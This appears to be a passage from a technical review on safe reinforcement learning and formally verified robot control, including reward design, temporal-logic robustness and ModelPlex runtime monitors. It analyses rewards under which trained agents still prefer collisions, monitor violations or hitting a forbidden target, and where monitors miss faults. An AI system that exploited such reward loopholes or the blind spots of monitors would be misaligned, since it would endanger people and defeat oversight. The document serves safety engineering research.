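A penalty may fail to prevent violations even when it outweighs any possible reward. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a system to play the video game Pong and penalized it for entering one area of the screen. The penalty exceeded anything the system could earn in a game, yet it never stopped entering the area. As it kept learning, it periodically lost what it had learned about the size of the penalty. A separate component that blocked the forbidden moves prevented every violation in that game.

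### Rewards since 2021

Under some later reward functions, driving can still score higher than staying still even when it causes collisions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and deducts 0.75 for each collision, after which the car may continue. A car that collides once and then arrives earns 0.25 points, more than one that never moves. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these two terms, driving scores higher on average than staying still even if 60% of trips end by hitting someone.

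Other designs prevent progress from offsetting a crash. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the whole score for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5, however far the car got. Crashing therefore scores worse than parking, but the penalty is finite, so a small enough risk of crashing can still be worth taking. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) punishes violations by ending the drive or by multiplying the credit for route completion by a factor below one. This simple reward led to better driving than more complicated ones. But ending a drive takes away only the reward the car could still have earned, so this punishment alone has little effect near the destination.

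Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, vary the collision penalty between simulated cars so that each car meets both careful and reckless drivers in training. For a car moving at 10 m/s, the penalty ranges from 0 to 2 points, while reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. At that speed, the most careful cars would need to reach eight waypoints to make up for a collision, while the most reckless lose almost nothing.

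*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a way that applies to a reward, so researchers set the collision penalty by hand.

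## Translating logical safety conditions into numbers

A designer can calculate a safety penalty from the logical condition the robot must satisfy, instead of inventing one. The result is a robustness value, a number that is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. This is more useful to an optimiser than "true" or "false" because it shows whether a small change helps. But it can favour behaviour that the condition forbids, even if its sign is always right.

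### From a formula to a number

A corridor robot moving at 1 m/s may accelerate only if its gap d to the nearest person is more than 2.36 m. The designer turns this condition into a number by subtracting 2.36 from d. The result is 0.64 at a gap of 3 m and −0.36 at a gap of 2 m. A few rules extend this method to longer formulas.

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x > y or x ≥ y | x − y |
| not P | the value of P with its sign reversed |
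| P and Q | the smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | the larger of the two values |
| P always holds | the smallest value of P during the period |
| P eventually holds | the largest value of P during the period |

The last two rules belong to signal temporal logic, which is used for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the gap always exceeds 1 m during the next ten seconds". The score for "always" is the smallest value over the period, so a single collision determines it, however many people the robot has passed safely.

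*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents a tool built on these rules. A user writes a task such as "reach q, then reach p, while avoiding the obstacle and keeping some fuel", and the tool turns it into a reward for a learning system. In tests, the learned controllers completed each task at least 97% of the time.

### Where the rules go wrong

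The formula for passive safety, v ≠ 0 → ‖p − q‖ > 0, means the same as "the robot's speed is zero or the distance is more than zero". An equality such as v = 0 combines v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, so its value is the smaller of v and −v, which is −|v|. The whole formula therefore becomes

max(−|v|, ‖p − q‖)

This number is never negative because a distance is never negative. It is 0 both when the robot drives into someone at 1 m/s, where the formula is false, and when someone touches a parked robot, where the formula is true. The condition d > v²/2b + Vv/b from the stopping proof translates much better, because its value is the barrier function h, which becomes negative while there is still a gap between the robot and the person.

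Zero is ambiguous in simpler formulas too. At a gap of exactly 2.36 m, "d ≥ 2.36" is true and "d > 2.36" is false, but both have the value 0.

Taking a minimum also means comparing quantities in different units. Suppose the robot has 0.05 m to spare on distance and 0.10 m/s to spare on speed. Distance is the critical condition because 0.05 is the smaller number. If a programmer switches only the distances to centimetres, the margins become 5 and 0.10, and speed becomes critical even though the robot's situation is the same. In the example task by Jothimurugan and colleagues, the reward is the smallest of several numbers that include a distance and an amount of fuel. A designer can divide each margin by a typical size, but choosing those sizes is much like choosing penalty weights.

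An equality scores at most zero. Joining it to another condition with "and" takes the minimum of the two scores, so the result can't show how large a positive margin the other condition has. If a rule requires "the robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s² and the gap exceeds 1 m", a robot that brakes correctly scores 0 whether the gap is 1.1 m or 5 m.

Even without equalities, a minimum depends only on the worst term. If the robot is 10 cm too close to each of two people, moving away from one of them leaves the score at −0.10, so a learning system that tries this gets no signal that it helped.

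Most learning systems maximise an average over many runs. Suppose one plan always keeps a margin of 0.1 m, while another has a margin of 2 m in nine runs out of ten and falls 0.5 m short in the tenth. The average margins are 0.1 m and 1.75 m, so the system selects the second plan, even though it breaks the safety condition in 10% of runs.

### A reward from a verified speed controller

Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid several of these problems. They trained simulated cars to drive as fast as possible within speed limits, with no people on the road. Their starting point was a model of a train protection system in differential dynamic logic. From it they derived a runtime monitor, a formula that checks whether a control decision fits the model. (The next section explains how engineers derive monitors.)

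The monitor accepts a decision in any of three cases:

- the car is at or below its cruising speed, its acceleration is within the permitted range, and the distance to a given place is more than S
- the car is at or above its cruising speed, it is not accelerating, and the distance is more than S
- the distance is S or less, and the car brakes fully

Here S is the distance the car needs to slow down to a speed L:

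S = (v² − L²)/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If L is zero, this distance equals the one in the stopping proof for a stationary obstacle. The simulated car can accelerate and brake at 3 m/s² and makes a control decision every 0.1 s. It needs 66 m to slow from 80 to 40 km/h.

Qian and Mitsch translated the monitor with the usual minimum and maximum but treated equalities separately. If an equality in an "and" holds, they ignore it and use the value of the other conditions. If it fails, the value is minus the size of the error. They proved that a positive value always means the monitor accepts the decision, and a negative value always means the monitor rejects it. Zero is inconclusive when the formula mixes ">" with "≥", as this monitor's formula does.

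This lemma covers the sign of the value but not its size. Suppose the car is below its cruising speed and 1 m past the point where it should have started to brake. The case for normal driving then has the value −1, in metres. In the case for full braking, the value is minus the difference between the car's acceleration and −3 m/s². The score is the larger of these two values, so it is −1 whether the car accelerates fully, coasts or brakes at 2 m/s². Only harder braking improves it. The score correctly shows a violation, but at that moment the learner scores no better for braking gently than for accelerating fully.

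### What the trained cars did

The simulated road had limits of 50, 80 and 40 km/h on successive stretches of 250 m, followed by another 50 km/h stretch. The simulator's standard reward deducts points for slow driving, energy use, jerky movement and speeding. Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding term with the monitor's value in three ways:

- a penalty that applies only when the monitor rejects a decision, and is always large enough to outweigh the other terms in that step
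- the same kind of penalty after rescaling the parts that concern speed
- potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the value from one step to the next

Qian and Mitsch also tried two ways of matching the model's variables to the road. In the natural version, L is the next speed limit, and the car has to reach it before that stretch begins. In the other, L is the current limit, and the car has until the end of the stretch to comply. They chose this odd version to test how strongly the monitor could influence the car.

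In the natural version, a car travelling at 80 km/h must brake fully when it is 50 m from the 40 km/h stretch. In the other version, S is only 4.5 m, so the car may enter the slow stretch at 80 km/h. The proof is equally valid for both versions because it shows only that the car has slowed to speed L by a certain place, not that someone has matched L to the right road sign.

The table shows how many rounds of training passed before each reward levelled off, and how the cars then drove.

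| Reward | Deadline for meeting a limit | Training rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not applicable | 3,000 | Drove closest to the limits |
| Monitor penalty | Start of the stretch | 1,250 | Some cars were too fast when a lower limit began |
| Monitor penalty | End of the stretch | 1,750 | No monitor violations |
| Rescaled monitor penalty | End of the stretch | 3,000 | Violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h stretch |
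| Potential-based shaping | End of the stretch | 2,250 | No monitor violations |

Qian and Mitsch conclude that most of the new rewards sped up training. This is hard to judge because the car with the standard reward trained with a learning rate ten times that of the others.

Qian and Mitsch allow any rescaling that leaves zero at zero and keeps positive values positive and negative values negative. The sign of the rescaled number therefore still shows whether the car has violated the monitor's rules. The car with the rescaled reward still broke those rules. Whether the car avoids a violation depends on how the penalty compares with everything it gains by speeding, including gains in later steps.

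One of their examples of rescaling, meant as a strong penalty, cubes every negative value. This turns a violation of 2 into 8 but a violation of 0.1 into 0.001, so it weakens the penalty for small violations. The rescaling for the car in the table enlarged speeding violations of nearly every size, but the car still violated the monitor.

Potential-based shaping has a different limit, because an unsafe behaviour that is best under the original reward is still best after shaping. If the monitor's value falls from 2 to −1 when the car starts to speed, the car loses 3 points, and it gets them back when the value returns to 2. Over a whole trip these changes cancel, apart from the difference between the last value and the first. (If the learner discounts later rewards, the shaping has to use the same discount.) The method is popular because it can speed up learning without changing which behaviour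 is best. The car trained this way did not violate the monitor. The shaping may have helped it learn, but could not have made a speeding strategy any less optimal.

For the violations that remained, Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a safety filter based on the same logic.

### Tasks that never end

Some requirements concern behaviour without a time limit, such as "keep returning to the charging station and never enter the operating theatre". Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, which describes endless sequences of events. To train a robot on these requirements, they convert the formula into an automaton that tracks which parts of the task the robot has completed, and attach rewards to the automaton's steps.

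Sadigh and colleagues proposed a general method of this kind. They claimed that if some strategy satisfies the formula with certainty, then with suitable settings any strategy that maximises the reward will too. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) disproved this with two small examples.

In one example, a robot must end up in either of two parking places, stay there, and never enter a forbidden cell. Its first move takes it to one of the two places at random, so it can meet all these conditions by staying where it lands. But the translation rewards staying in only one place, which the designer has to pick in advance. A robot that lands in the other place earns more reward by moving on. If the possible outcomes of each move are equally likely, moving on takes it back to the start half of the time and into the forbidden cell the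 other half. The strategy with the highest reward therefore fails in a third of runs, while staying after the first move never fails.

In the other example, the robot collects a reward each time it makes progress. A reliable strategy makes progress on every second step, forever. A risky strategy has probability p of making progress on every step and otherwise fails. The formula requires only that progress never stops, so the reliable strategy is better. But average reward favours the risky strategy whenever p is above one half.

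Hahn and colleagues repaired the method by changing both the kind of automaton and the reward. Each time the automaton registers progress, the run ends in a special success state with a small probability, and the learner maximises the chance of reaching that state. If progress never stops, the run eventually reaches it, however rare the progress is. They proved that when the probability of ending is small enough, the learner's best strategy also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of automaton and still describes designing a faithful reward for the older kind as difficult, if not impossible.

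A correct translation did not always lead to a correct strategy. In one test, a path with many signs of progress led to failure, while a path with none at first led to success. In theory, the learner should have chosen the successful path at every setting, but when the probability of ending was high, it rated both paths equally after 20,000 training runs, and its strategy succeeded only half the time.

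Scoring can also go wrong for tasks with a time limit, by ranking a failed attempt above a successful one. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) describes a robot that has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. It earns a point for each stage of the task, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by 10%. A robot that collects the blue flag after 10 steps and then runs out of time scores 0.39, while one that completes the task, collecting flags after 16 and 20 steps, scores only 0.34.

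Kwon and colleagues then added a penalty for every step without progress. Of the three strategies they compared, walking straight onto the yellow flag now scored best, because it ended the run and so stopped the penalties. Their solution is to measure the robot's success rate during training and make the unfinished stages count for more if that rate is too low.

### Limits on any translation

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward of the most common type can avoid such failures altogether, even for the simplest safety property.

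Most learning systems discount later rewards. Suppose the corridor robot earns one point for each decision without a collision, and each point is worth 1% less than the one before. On one route, the robot has a 10% chance of colliding immediately and otherwise never collides. On another, it is certain to collide after a minute, or 1,200 decisions. The expected score is 90 for the first route and 99.999 for the second, so a robot that maximizes expected score takes the second.

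A weaker discount would fix this example, but then a collision after an hour or a week would cause the same problem. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward is right for all possible probabilities, even if it depends on everything the robot has done so far. Averaging the reward over an endless run works for this property. The first route then scores 0.9 and the second 0, which are their probabilities of never colliding.

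Alur and colleagues left open whether average rewards can express every formula of linear temporal logic. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) presents a way to translate every such formula into average rewards. It also presents a learning method that approaches the best strategy in the limit, but it doesn't give a number of trials after which the strategy is good enough.

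Alur and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal safety after a number of trials that is independent of the unknown probabilities. Suppose two manoeuvres both look free of risk, but one of them causes a collision once in a billion decisions. At 20 decisions per second, the first collision would come after about 19 months on average. If the robot operates forever, that collision is certain, so its safety depends entirely on choosing the other manoeuvre. Yet a million trials would almost certainly show no difference between the two, and for any fixed number of trials there is a risk too small to notice.

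The result matters less in practice because real robots don't operate forever. Over an eight-hour shift, the same risk adds up to about 0.06%, and choosing the wrong manoeuvre makes little difference.

### Alternatives to the minimum

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, looked for a better way to translate "and" than taking the minimum. They wanted the result to rise when any one of several equal values rises, so that a learning algorithm can detect partial progress. They call this property shadow-lifting, because the minimum hides changes in every value except the lowest. They also wanted the sign to show whether the condition holds, and the result to stay the same when a designer writes the same condition twice, but some of these requirements conflict.

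Optimisers work best with smooth functions, which have no kinks, but no smooth function can meet the other two requirements. If one condition has the value 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because the result changes sign there. The function is therefore flat along both axes at the point where both values are 0, and if it is smooth, it must also be flat along the diagonal there. But when both conditions have the same value, the result should equal that value, so the function has to rise along the diagonal.

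Shadow-lifting can also conflict with the rules for grouping conditions. In ordinary logic, "P and Q and R" means the same however the parts are grouped. If grouping also made no difference when combining numbers, and repeating a condition changed nothing, then the values 1, 1 and 1.1 would give the same result as 1, 1.1 and 1.1, since both lists reduce to 1 and 1.1. Raising one value from 1 to 1.1 would then have no effect, which shadow-lifting is supposed to prevent.

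Varnai and Dimarogonas accepted a measure that depends on how the conditions are grouped and is not smooth everywhere. It is a weighted average in which the worst value counts most, and a parameter ν sets how close it is to the minimum. The measure has the right sign, and when all the values are equal, raising any one of them raises the result. But it has a strange side effect. Suppose the corridor robot is 10 cm too close to each of two people, and ν is 3.

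| Margins for the two people | Minimum | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 m and −0.10 m | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| −0.10 m and −0.05 m | −0.100 | −0.093 |
| −0.10 m and +1.00 m | −0.100 | −0.100 |

When a robot is too close to two people, moving 5 cm away from one of them improves its score, but moving far enough away to be safe from that person removes the improvement. As long as the robot stays too close to the other person, it scores best by being slightly too close to both. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that every measure with all the properties on their list must sometimes fall when one of its input values rises.

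One experiment compared the new measure with the minimum and with an older measure based on averages. A simulated robot had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 training attempts for each setting. When the robot had some initial guidance, both the new measure and the minimum led to a workable solution every time, and the new measure took 20–25% less training than the minimum did. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 84% of attempts and the new measure in only 60%. The older measure did worse than either at every level of guidance.

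### Machine-checked translations

Pen-and-paper arguments about such measures are easy to get wrong, so some researchers now check them by computer. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem prover Rocq, formerly called Coq, to compare seven differentiable logics, which are ways of turning formulas into numbers. It extends *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024).

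Four of the logics show what a designer has to trade.

| Logic | How it combines two values in an "and" | Rises when one of two equal values rises | Unchanged by repeating a condition | Independent of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | The smaller value | no | yes | yes |
| Product | One times the other | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | Their sum | yes | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | A weighted average | yes | yes | no |

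DL2 gives a comparison the value 0 if it holds and a negative value equal in size to the violation if it doesn't. For the corridor robot's required distance, this is the exact penalty from the previous section with a weight of 1. If a designer accidentally lists the same person twice, the penalty for coming too close to that person doubles.

The computer checks exposed several mistakes. In the product logic and its relatives, truth values must lie between 0 and 1. Some of the researchers had earlier added comparisons between real numbers to these logics without proving that the results stayed in that range, because it seemed obvious. Some results fell outside it, and the researchers had to correct the definitions. The original argument that the weighted average has the shadow-lifting property was also incomplete, and Affeldt and colleagues supplied the missing cases.

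They did not prove that the numbers always agree with ordinary true-or-false logic when formulas contain comparisons, and leave this to future work. For example, if the corridor robot needs a gap of 2.36 m and has only 2.26 m, their rule for comparisons in these logics gives the statement "the gap is large enough" a value of 0.98. A designer who counts anything above 0.95 as true would accept a robot that is 10 cm too close.

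A verified translation also leaves the training unverified. In the method Affeldt and colleagues describe, one search looks for the situation in which a neural network most violates the safety condition, and another adjusts the network to reduce that violation. The first search may miss the worst situation, and the second may stop before the violation is gone. Affeldt and colleagues mention a proposal by Chevallier and colleagues for training of this kind with certification by a theorem prover. Affeldt and colleagues themselves prove results about the formulas and the numbers derived from them, but not about the trained network. Engineers therefore still have to verify the network separately or check its commands while the robot runs.

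## Checking a running robot against the proved model

The passive safety theorem covers the corridor robot only while its brakes deliver 1 m/s², its decisions come at least every 0.05 seconds and nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Nobody can prove in advance that these conditions will hold in a real building, but the robot can check them while driving. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such checks, called runtime monitors, from the proved model. The theorem applies to the robot's actual motion as long as every check succeeds, and the robot brakes if one fails.

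### Finding the right condition

The simplest monitor, which checks the safety condition itself, would raise an alarm only when the moving robot was already touching someone. Checking the loop invariant would raise it earlier, but still too late. At 1 m/s, the alarm would come when the gap had shrunk to 2.10 m, and full braking from there may no longer be enough. Until then, the check would not show whether the brakes work or how fast people are moving.

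Mitsch and Platzer instead ask whether the model could have produced the change that the robot has just measured. If x stands for the state before a round of the control loop and x⁺ for the state after it, the question in differential dynamic logic is whether

⟨model⟩(x = x⁺)

is true, that is, whether at least one run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. If this holds for every round, and the robot started in a permitted state, then the whole drive so far is one of the runs that the theorem covers, and the theorem has proved all of those safe.

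### Reducing the question to arithmetic

A robot cannot search through the runs of a hybrid program 20 times a second, so the prover does the difficult part of the check once, before the robot sets off.

It begins by removing the loop, since a chain of permitted rounds is itself a permitted run. It then replaces each statement in the program with a condition on the old and new values. For the corridor robot, with t⁺ as the time since the last decision, this gives:

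| Part of the model | Condition on the measured values |
|---|---|
| The person picks a velocity between −V and V and keeps it | −Vt⁺ ≤ q⁺ − q ≤ Vt⁺ |
| The robot brakes, stays at rest or accelerates | a⁺ = −b, or v = 0 and a⁺ = 0, or "safe" holds and a⁺ = A |
| v′ = a | v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ |
| p′ = v | p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + a⁺t⁺²/2 |
| v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε | v ≥ 0, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε |

The first row takes the most work. It requires that some velocity w within the limits would have carried the person from q to q⁺. Quantifier elimination removes w and gives an equivalent condition, that the person has moved no further than Vt⁺.

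Mitsch and Platzer treat the result as an unfinished proof. They remove the conditions that are always true, and the robot checks the rest using its measurements. Checking takes little time because the robot only inserts numbers into a fixed formula. For an earlier model of a ground robot avoiding obstacles, KeYmaera X took 23 seconds to produce a formula with 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for checking the controller. Mitsch and colleagues also derived monitors from their obstacle avoidance models.

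### Checking the controller and checking the world

The robot evaluates these conditions at two moments in each round.

The **controller monitor** checks the chosen acceleration before it reaches the motors. If the model does not permit that choice, the robot discards it and brakes. The safety guarantee still holds because the model always permits braking and the robot's actual motion still matches the model's equations.

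At the start of the next round, the **model monitor** compares the new measurements with the previous ones to check the theorem's assumptions about the brakes, the timing and the person's movement. If the check fails, one of these assumptions was false during the last interval. The robot brakes in this case too, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated both monitors on a water tank whose controller must keep it from overflowing. After 4 seconds the controller commanded too strong an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Later the controller commanded a permitted flow, but an unexpected extra inflow raised the level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was correct. The model monitor detected the extra inflow at the next decision, 2 seconds after it began, and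 the disturbance was small enough that draining kept the tank safe.

An older method called Simplex also switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one when necessary. ModelPlex adds the check on the physical world and a proof that the switching conditions are correct.

Real measurements never fit equations such as v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor derived from an ideal model would make the robot brake constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build the expected errors into the model before proving it safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure the state only partially.

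Such tolerances make the monitor less sensitive. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 8 cm between decisions. If each position reading can be off by 1 cm, the person may appear to cover 10 cm, so the monitor has to accept apparent speeds of up to 2.0 m/s. With errors of 2 cm, it has to accept up to 2.4 m/s. Comparing readings half a second apart would lower the 2.4 m/s limit to 1.68 m/s but delay the alarm.

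Weak brakes are even harder to detect this way. If the brakes deliver only half of b, the robot's speed after 0.05 seconds differs from the model's by 2.5 cm/s. With a speed sensor that can be off by up to 10 cm/s, the monitor cannot detect that difference by comparing two consecutive readings, no matter how many pairs it checks separately.

### A person moving at 2.2 m/s

Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it covers 11 cm between two decisions, a speed of 2.2 m/s. The proof assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, or 8 cm between decisions. If the position readings are accurate to 1 cm, the model monitor's check fails and the robot brakes fully.

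The result depends on how far away the person is. To stop before a person approaching at 2.2 m/s reaches it, the robot needs 0.5 m for its own braking and 2.2 m for the person's movement, or 2.70 m in total. The invariant guaranteed only 2.10 m.

| Gap when braking starts | If the person keeps coming at 2.2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 10 m | The robot stops with 7.30 m to spare |
| 3 m | The robot stops with 30 cm to spare |
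| 2.40 m | They collide while the robot is moving at 0.13 m/s |
| 2.10 m | They collide while the robot is moving at 0.26 m/s |

If the fast walker is far away, the early alarm gives the robot plenty of time to stop. Once it has stopped, passive safety holds whatever the person's speed. At the shortest distance, braking cannot prevent the collision, but it reduces the collision speed from 3.2 m/s to about 2.5 m/s. This cuts the impact energy by about 40% if the robot is much heavier than the person.

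The table assumes that the person does not speed up further. Even someone 4 m away can reach the robot before it stops if they accelerate to 4 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the deviation from the model stays within a known limit, so without such a limit, braking may not prevent a collision.

They also describe a prediction monitor, which accepts a command only if the invariant would still hold at the next decision, even with a bounded disturbance in the physics. The corridor robot would need only 3 cm more distance to allow for one interval in which the person moves at 2.2 m/s. But if the person keeps up that speed while the robot brakes for a full second, they move an extra 60 cm. A designer who wants a guarantee for this case has to prove the model with V = 2.2 m/s, and the robot then needs a distance of 3.02 m to accelerate, instead of 2.36 m.

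Braking is also a poor fallback when the brakes are faulty. If braking strength suddenly drops to half the assumed value, the robot needs 4.20 m to stop from 1 m/s near people walking at 1.6 m/s. The monitor may detect the fault, but the robot has no other way to stop.

### Controllers that nobody has proved safe

The controller monitor uses only the measured state and the proposed command, so it works the same way whether the controller is an optimiser, a neural network or a program with mistakes in it. Barrier-function filters have the same advantage, but the monitor's condition comes from a proof about the complete hybrid system.

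Suppose a neural network controls the corridor robot's acceleration, the gap is 2.20 m and the speed is 1 m/s. If the network outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the refined condition requires a gap of 2.30 m, so the robot brakes fully instead. If the network outputs braking at 0.5 m/s², the condition requires only 2.16 m, so the robot carries out the command. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof.

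The monitor does not make a bad controller useful. If a network always proposed full acceleration near people, the robot would repeatedly make emergency stops. The monitor also depends on its inputs. If the sensors miss a person entirely, both checks can succeed while the robot drives into that person. A later section covers faulty perception.

### From the proof to machine code

A monitor formula uses exact real numbers, which a robot's processor can only approximate. An error in rounding or in translating the formula into machine code could mean that the proof no longer applies to the running robot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that closes this gap between the formula and the machine code.

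VeriPhy starts with a model proved safe in KeYmaera X and generates a program around the untrusted controller. In each round, this program reads the sensors, gets a command from the controller, checks it, and sends either that command or the fallback to the motors. The program represents every quantity as an interval between two whole numbers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the interval for the gap is 235 to 237 cm, it is unknown whether the gap exceeds 236 cm. VeriPhy treats an unknown result as a failed check, so the robot brakes.

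CakeML, a compiler with a correctness proof, then translates the program into machine code. The prover Isabelle/HOL links the logic of KeYmaera X to the behaviour of the code. The guarantee still depends on some unproved parts, including the arithmetic solver and the sensor and motor drivers. It also requires that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

The researchers tested VeriPhy on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. The model was simpler than the corridor model because it assumed the robot could stop instantly. This was reasonable because the robot needed only about 2.5 cm to stop at that speed, and the researchers included that distance in a safety margin. They used a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near an obstacle. When the robot was 4.6 cm from the obstacle, the fallback took over, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm away.

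In simulations with an obstacle that moved maliciously, the model monitor detected the violation of the model's physical assumptions and triggered the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues write in their text that braking then kept the robot safe, but their figure caption reports a collision caused by the environment. Either outcome is consistent with the proof, which does not apply when the physical assumptions fail.

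### Faster driving and more failed checks

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses VeriPhy for the accelerating vehicle on widened paths mentioned earlier. A planner gives the vehicle waypoints, each with a speed range. The theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays close to its path and that its speed is within the given range when it reaches a waypoint. The theorem does not directly cover collisions with people, so the planner has to choose waypoints and speeds that prevent them.

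The widened path lets the vehicle stray from the ideal line or arc within a tolerance. The researchers set this tolerance to 1 m and tested several steering programs and amateur drivers in a car simulator with more detailed physics than the model's. The table shows average speeds and how often the two monitors failed. "Slow" and "fast" are versions of the same type of steering program.

| Course | Driver | Speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed |
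|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Slow program | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8% |
| | Fast program | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slow program | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4% |
| | Fast program | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide curves | Either program | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

On the first two courses, the car went outside the model more often when it drove faster. A designer can reduce these failures by slowing the car or increasing the tolerance, but a larger tolerance weakens the guarantee about where the car is.

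The formal guarantees apply most of the time for the programs on the first two courses, but not on the wide curves, where the physics check failed two thirds of the time. Bohrer and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantees apply most of the time is therefore too broad. The car never violated the safety property in any test, but on the wide curves the theorem mostly did not guarantee this.

### Learning under monitors

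Monitors can also restrict a reinforcement learning system while it is still learning. The system then tries only actions that the controller monitor permits, so it can explore without causing an accident, provided the model is right. (This differs from using the monitor's value as a reward, which leaves unsafe actions available.)

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses the case in which designers do not know which model is right. The learner starts with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. It drops any model that a measured change contradicts, and it may take an action only if every remaining model permits that action.

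Suppose the corridor robot has one model for a dry floor and another for a wet floor, where its brakes are half as strong. At first it has to obey both, so at 1 m/s it may accelerate only if the gap is more than 4.59 m. Once it has braked and slowed faster than it could on a wet floor, it can drop the wet-floor model, and the limit falls to 2.36 m. One version of the method chooses actions that help rule out models, such as briefly testing the brakes.

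Fulton and Platzer create the alternative models by changing a model's equations, control rules and proof together, so each new model comes with its own proof. The guarantee holds only if one of the models remains correct throughout. If the robot drops the wet-floor model in a dry corridor and then enters a freshly mopped one, the remaining model is wrong.

### Proving the network itself

A monitor blocks a network's unsafe outputs one at a time. The alternative is to prove before the robot drives that the network never produces any. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer took this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024).

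For the corridor robot, engineers would have to prove that the network's acceleration passes the controller check at every speed and gap that satisfy the invariant. With such a proof, the controller monitor would never need to override the network, so the robot would avoid sudden interventions. If the proof failed, engineers might find a speed and gap at which the network is unsafe, which they could use for further training.

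Each newly trained network needs its own proof, but the same monitor works for all of them. The network proof also relies on the same physical assumptions, so the robot still needs a model monitor to detect when its brakes are weaker or people walk faster than assumed.

Later work has continued to use monitors for neural networks. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* cites a 2025 study by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer that used ModelPlex to derive a safeguard for a neural network controlling a car.

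### The Autoware study

Daisuke Ishii's 2026 Autoware study applies the waypoint model to existing software. Autoware is an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, and the study covers the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands.

Ishii's proofs cover a slightly modified version of the 2019 waypoint model, not Autoware's code. Ishii had to redo the original proofs because current versions of KeYmaera X lack some of the commands they used. The proofs show that the modelled vehicle stays within a band around its path, has a suitable speed at the waypoint and always has some way of getting there.

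Ishii recorded Autoware's measurements and commands on 163 simulated routes in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. A separate program then checked whether the recordings satisfied the model's conditions. It divided each drive into overlapping stretches, each ending at a waypoint. The table gives the results for two simulators, with tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed.

| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
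|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

A stretch counted as reaching the waypoint only if both position and speed were within the tolerances. No stretch that met all the conditions missed the waypoint with any of the tolerances Ishii tried. This is evidence that the proved model matches the recordings, although the analysis left out stretches that ended before the car got as far as the waypoint. When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 5 cm, the share in the first row fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in the detailed one.

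The recordings also showed accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, even though the controller's settings limited its commands to 1 m/s². The model allowed at most 1.5 m/s², so these outliers violated its conditions.

Ishii wrote the monitor by hand instead of generating it with ModelPlex, and ran it only after the drives had ended, so it could not make the car brake. The check is fast enough to run while driving, but Ishii leaves doing so, and any proof about avoiding collisions, to future work.

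## What a proof leaves to be shown by other means

Every guarantee described so far has the same logical form: if the assumptions hold, no motion that the model allows violates the property. For the corridor robot, the proved formula is

start → [model](v ≠ 0 → ‖p − q‖ > 0)

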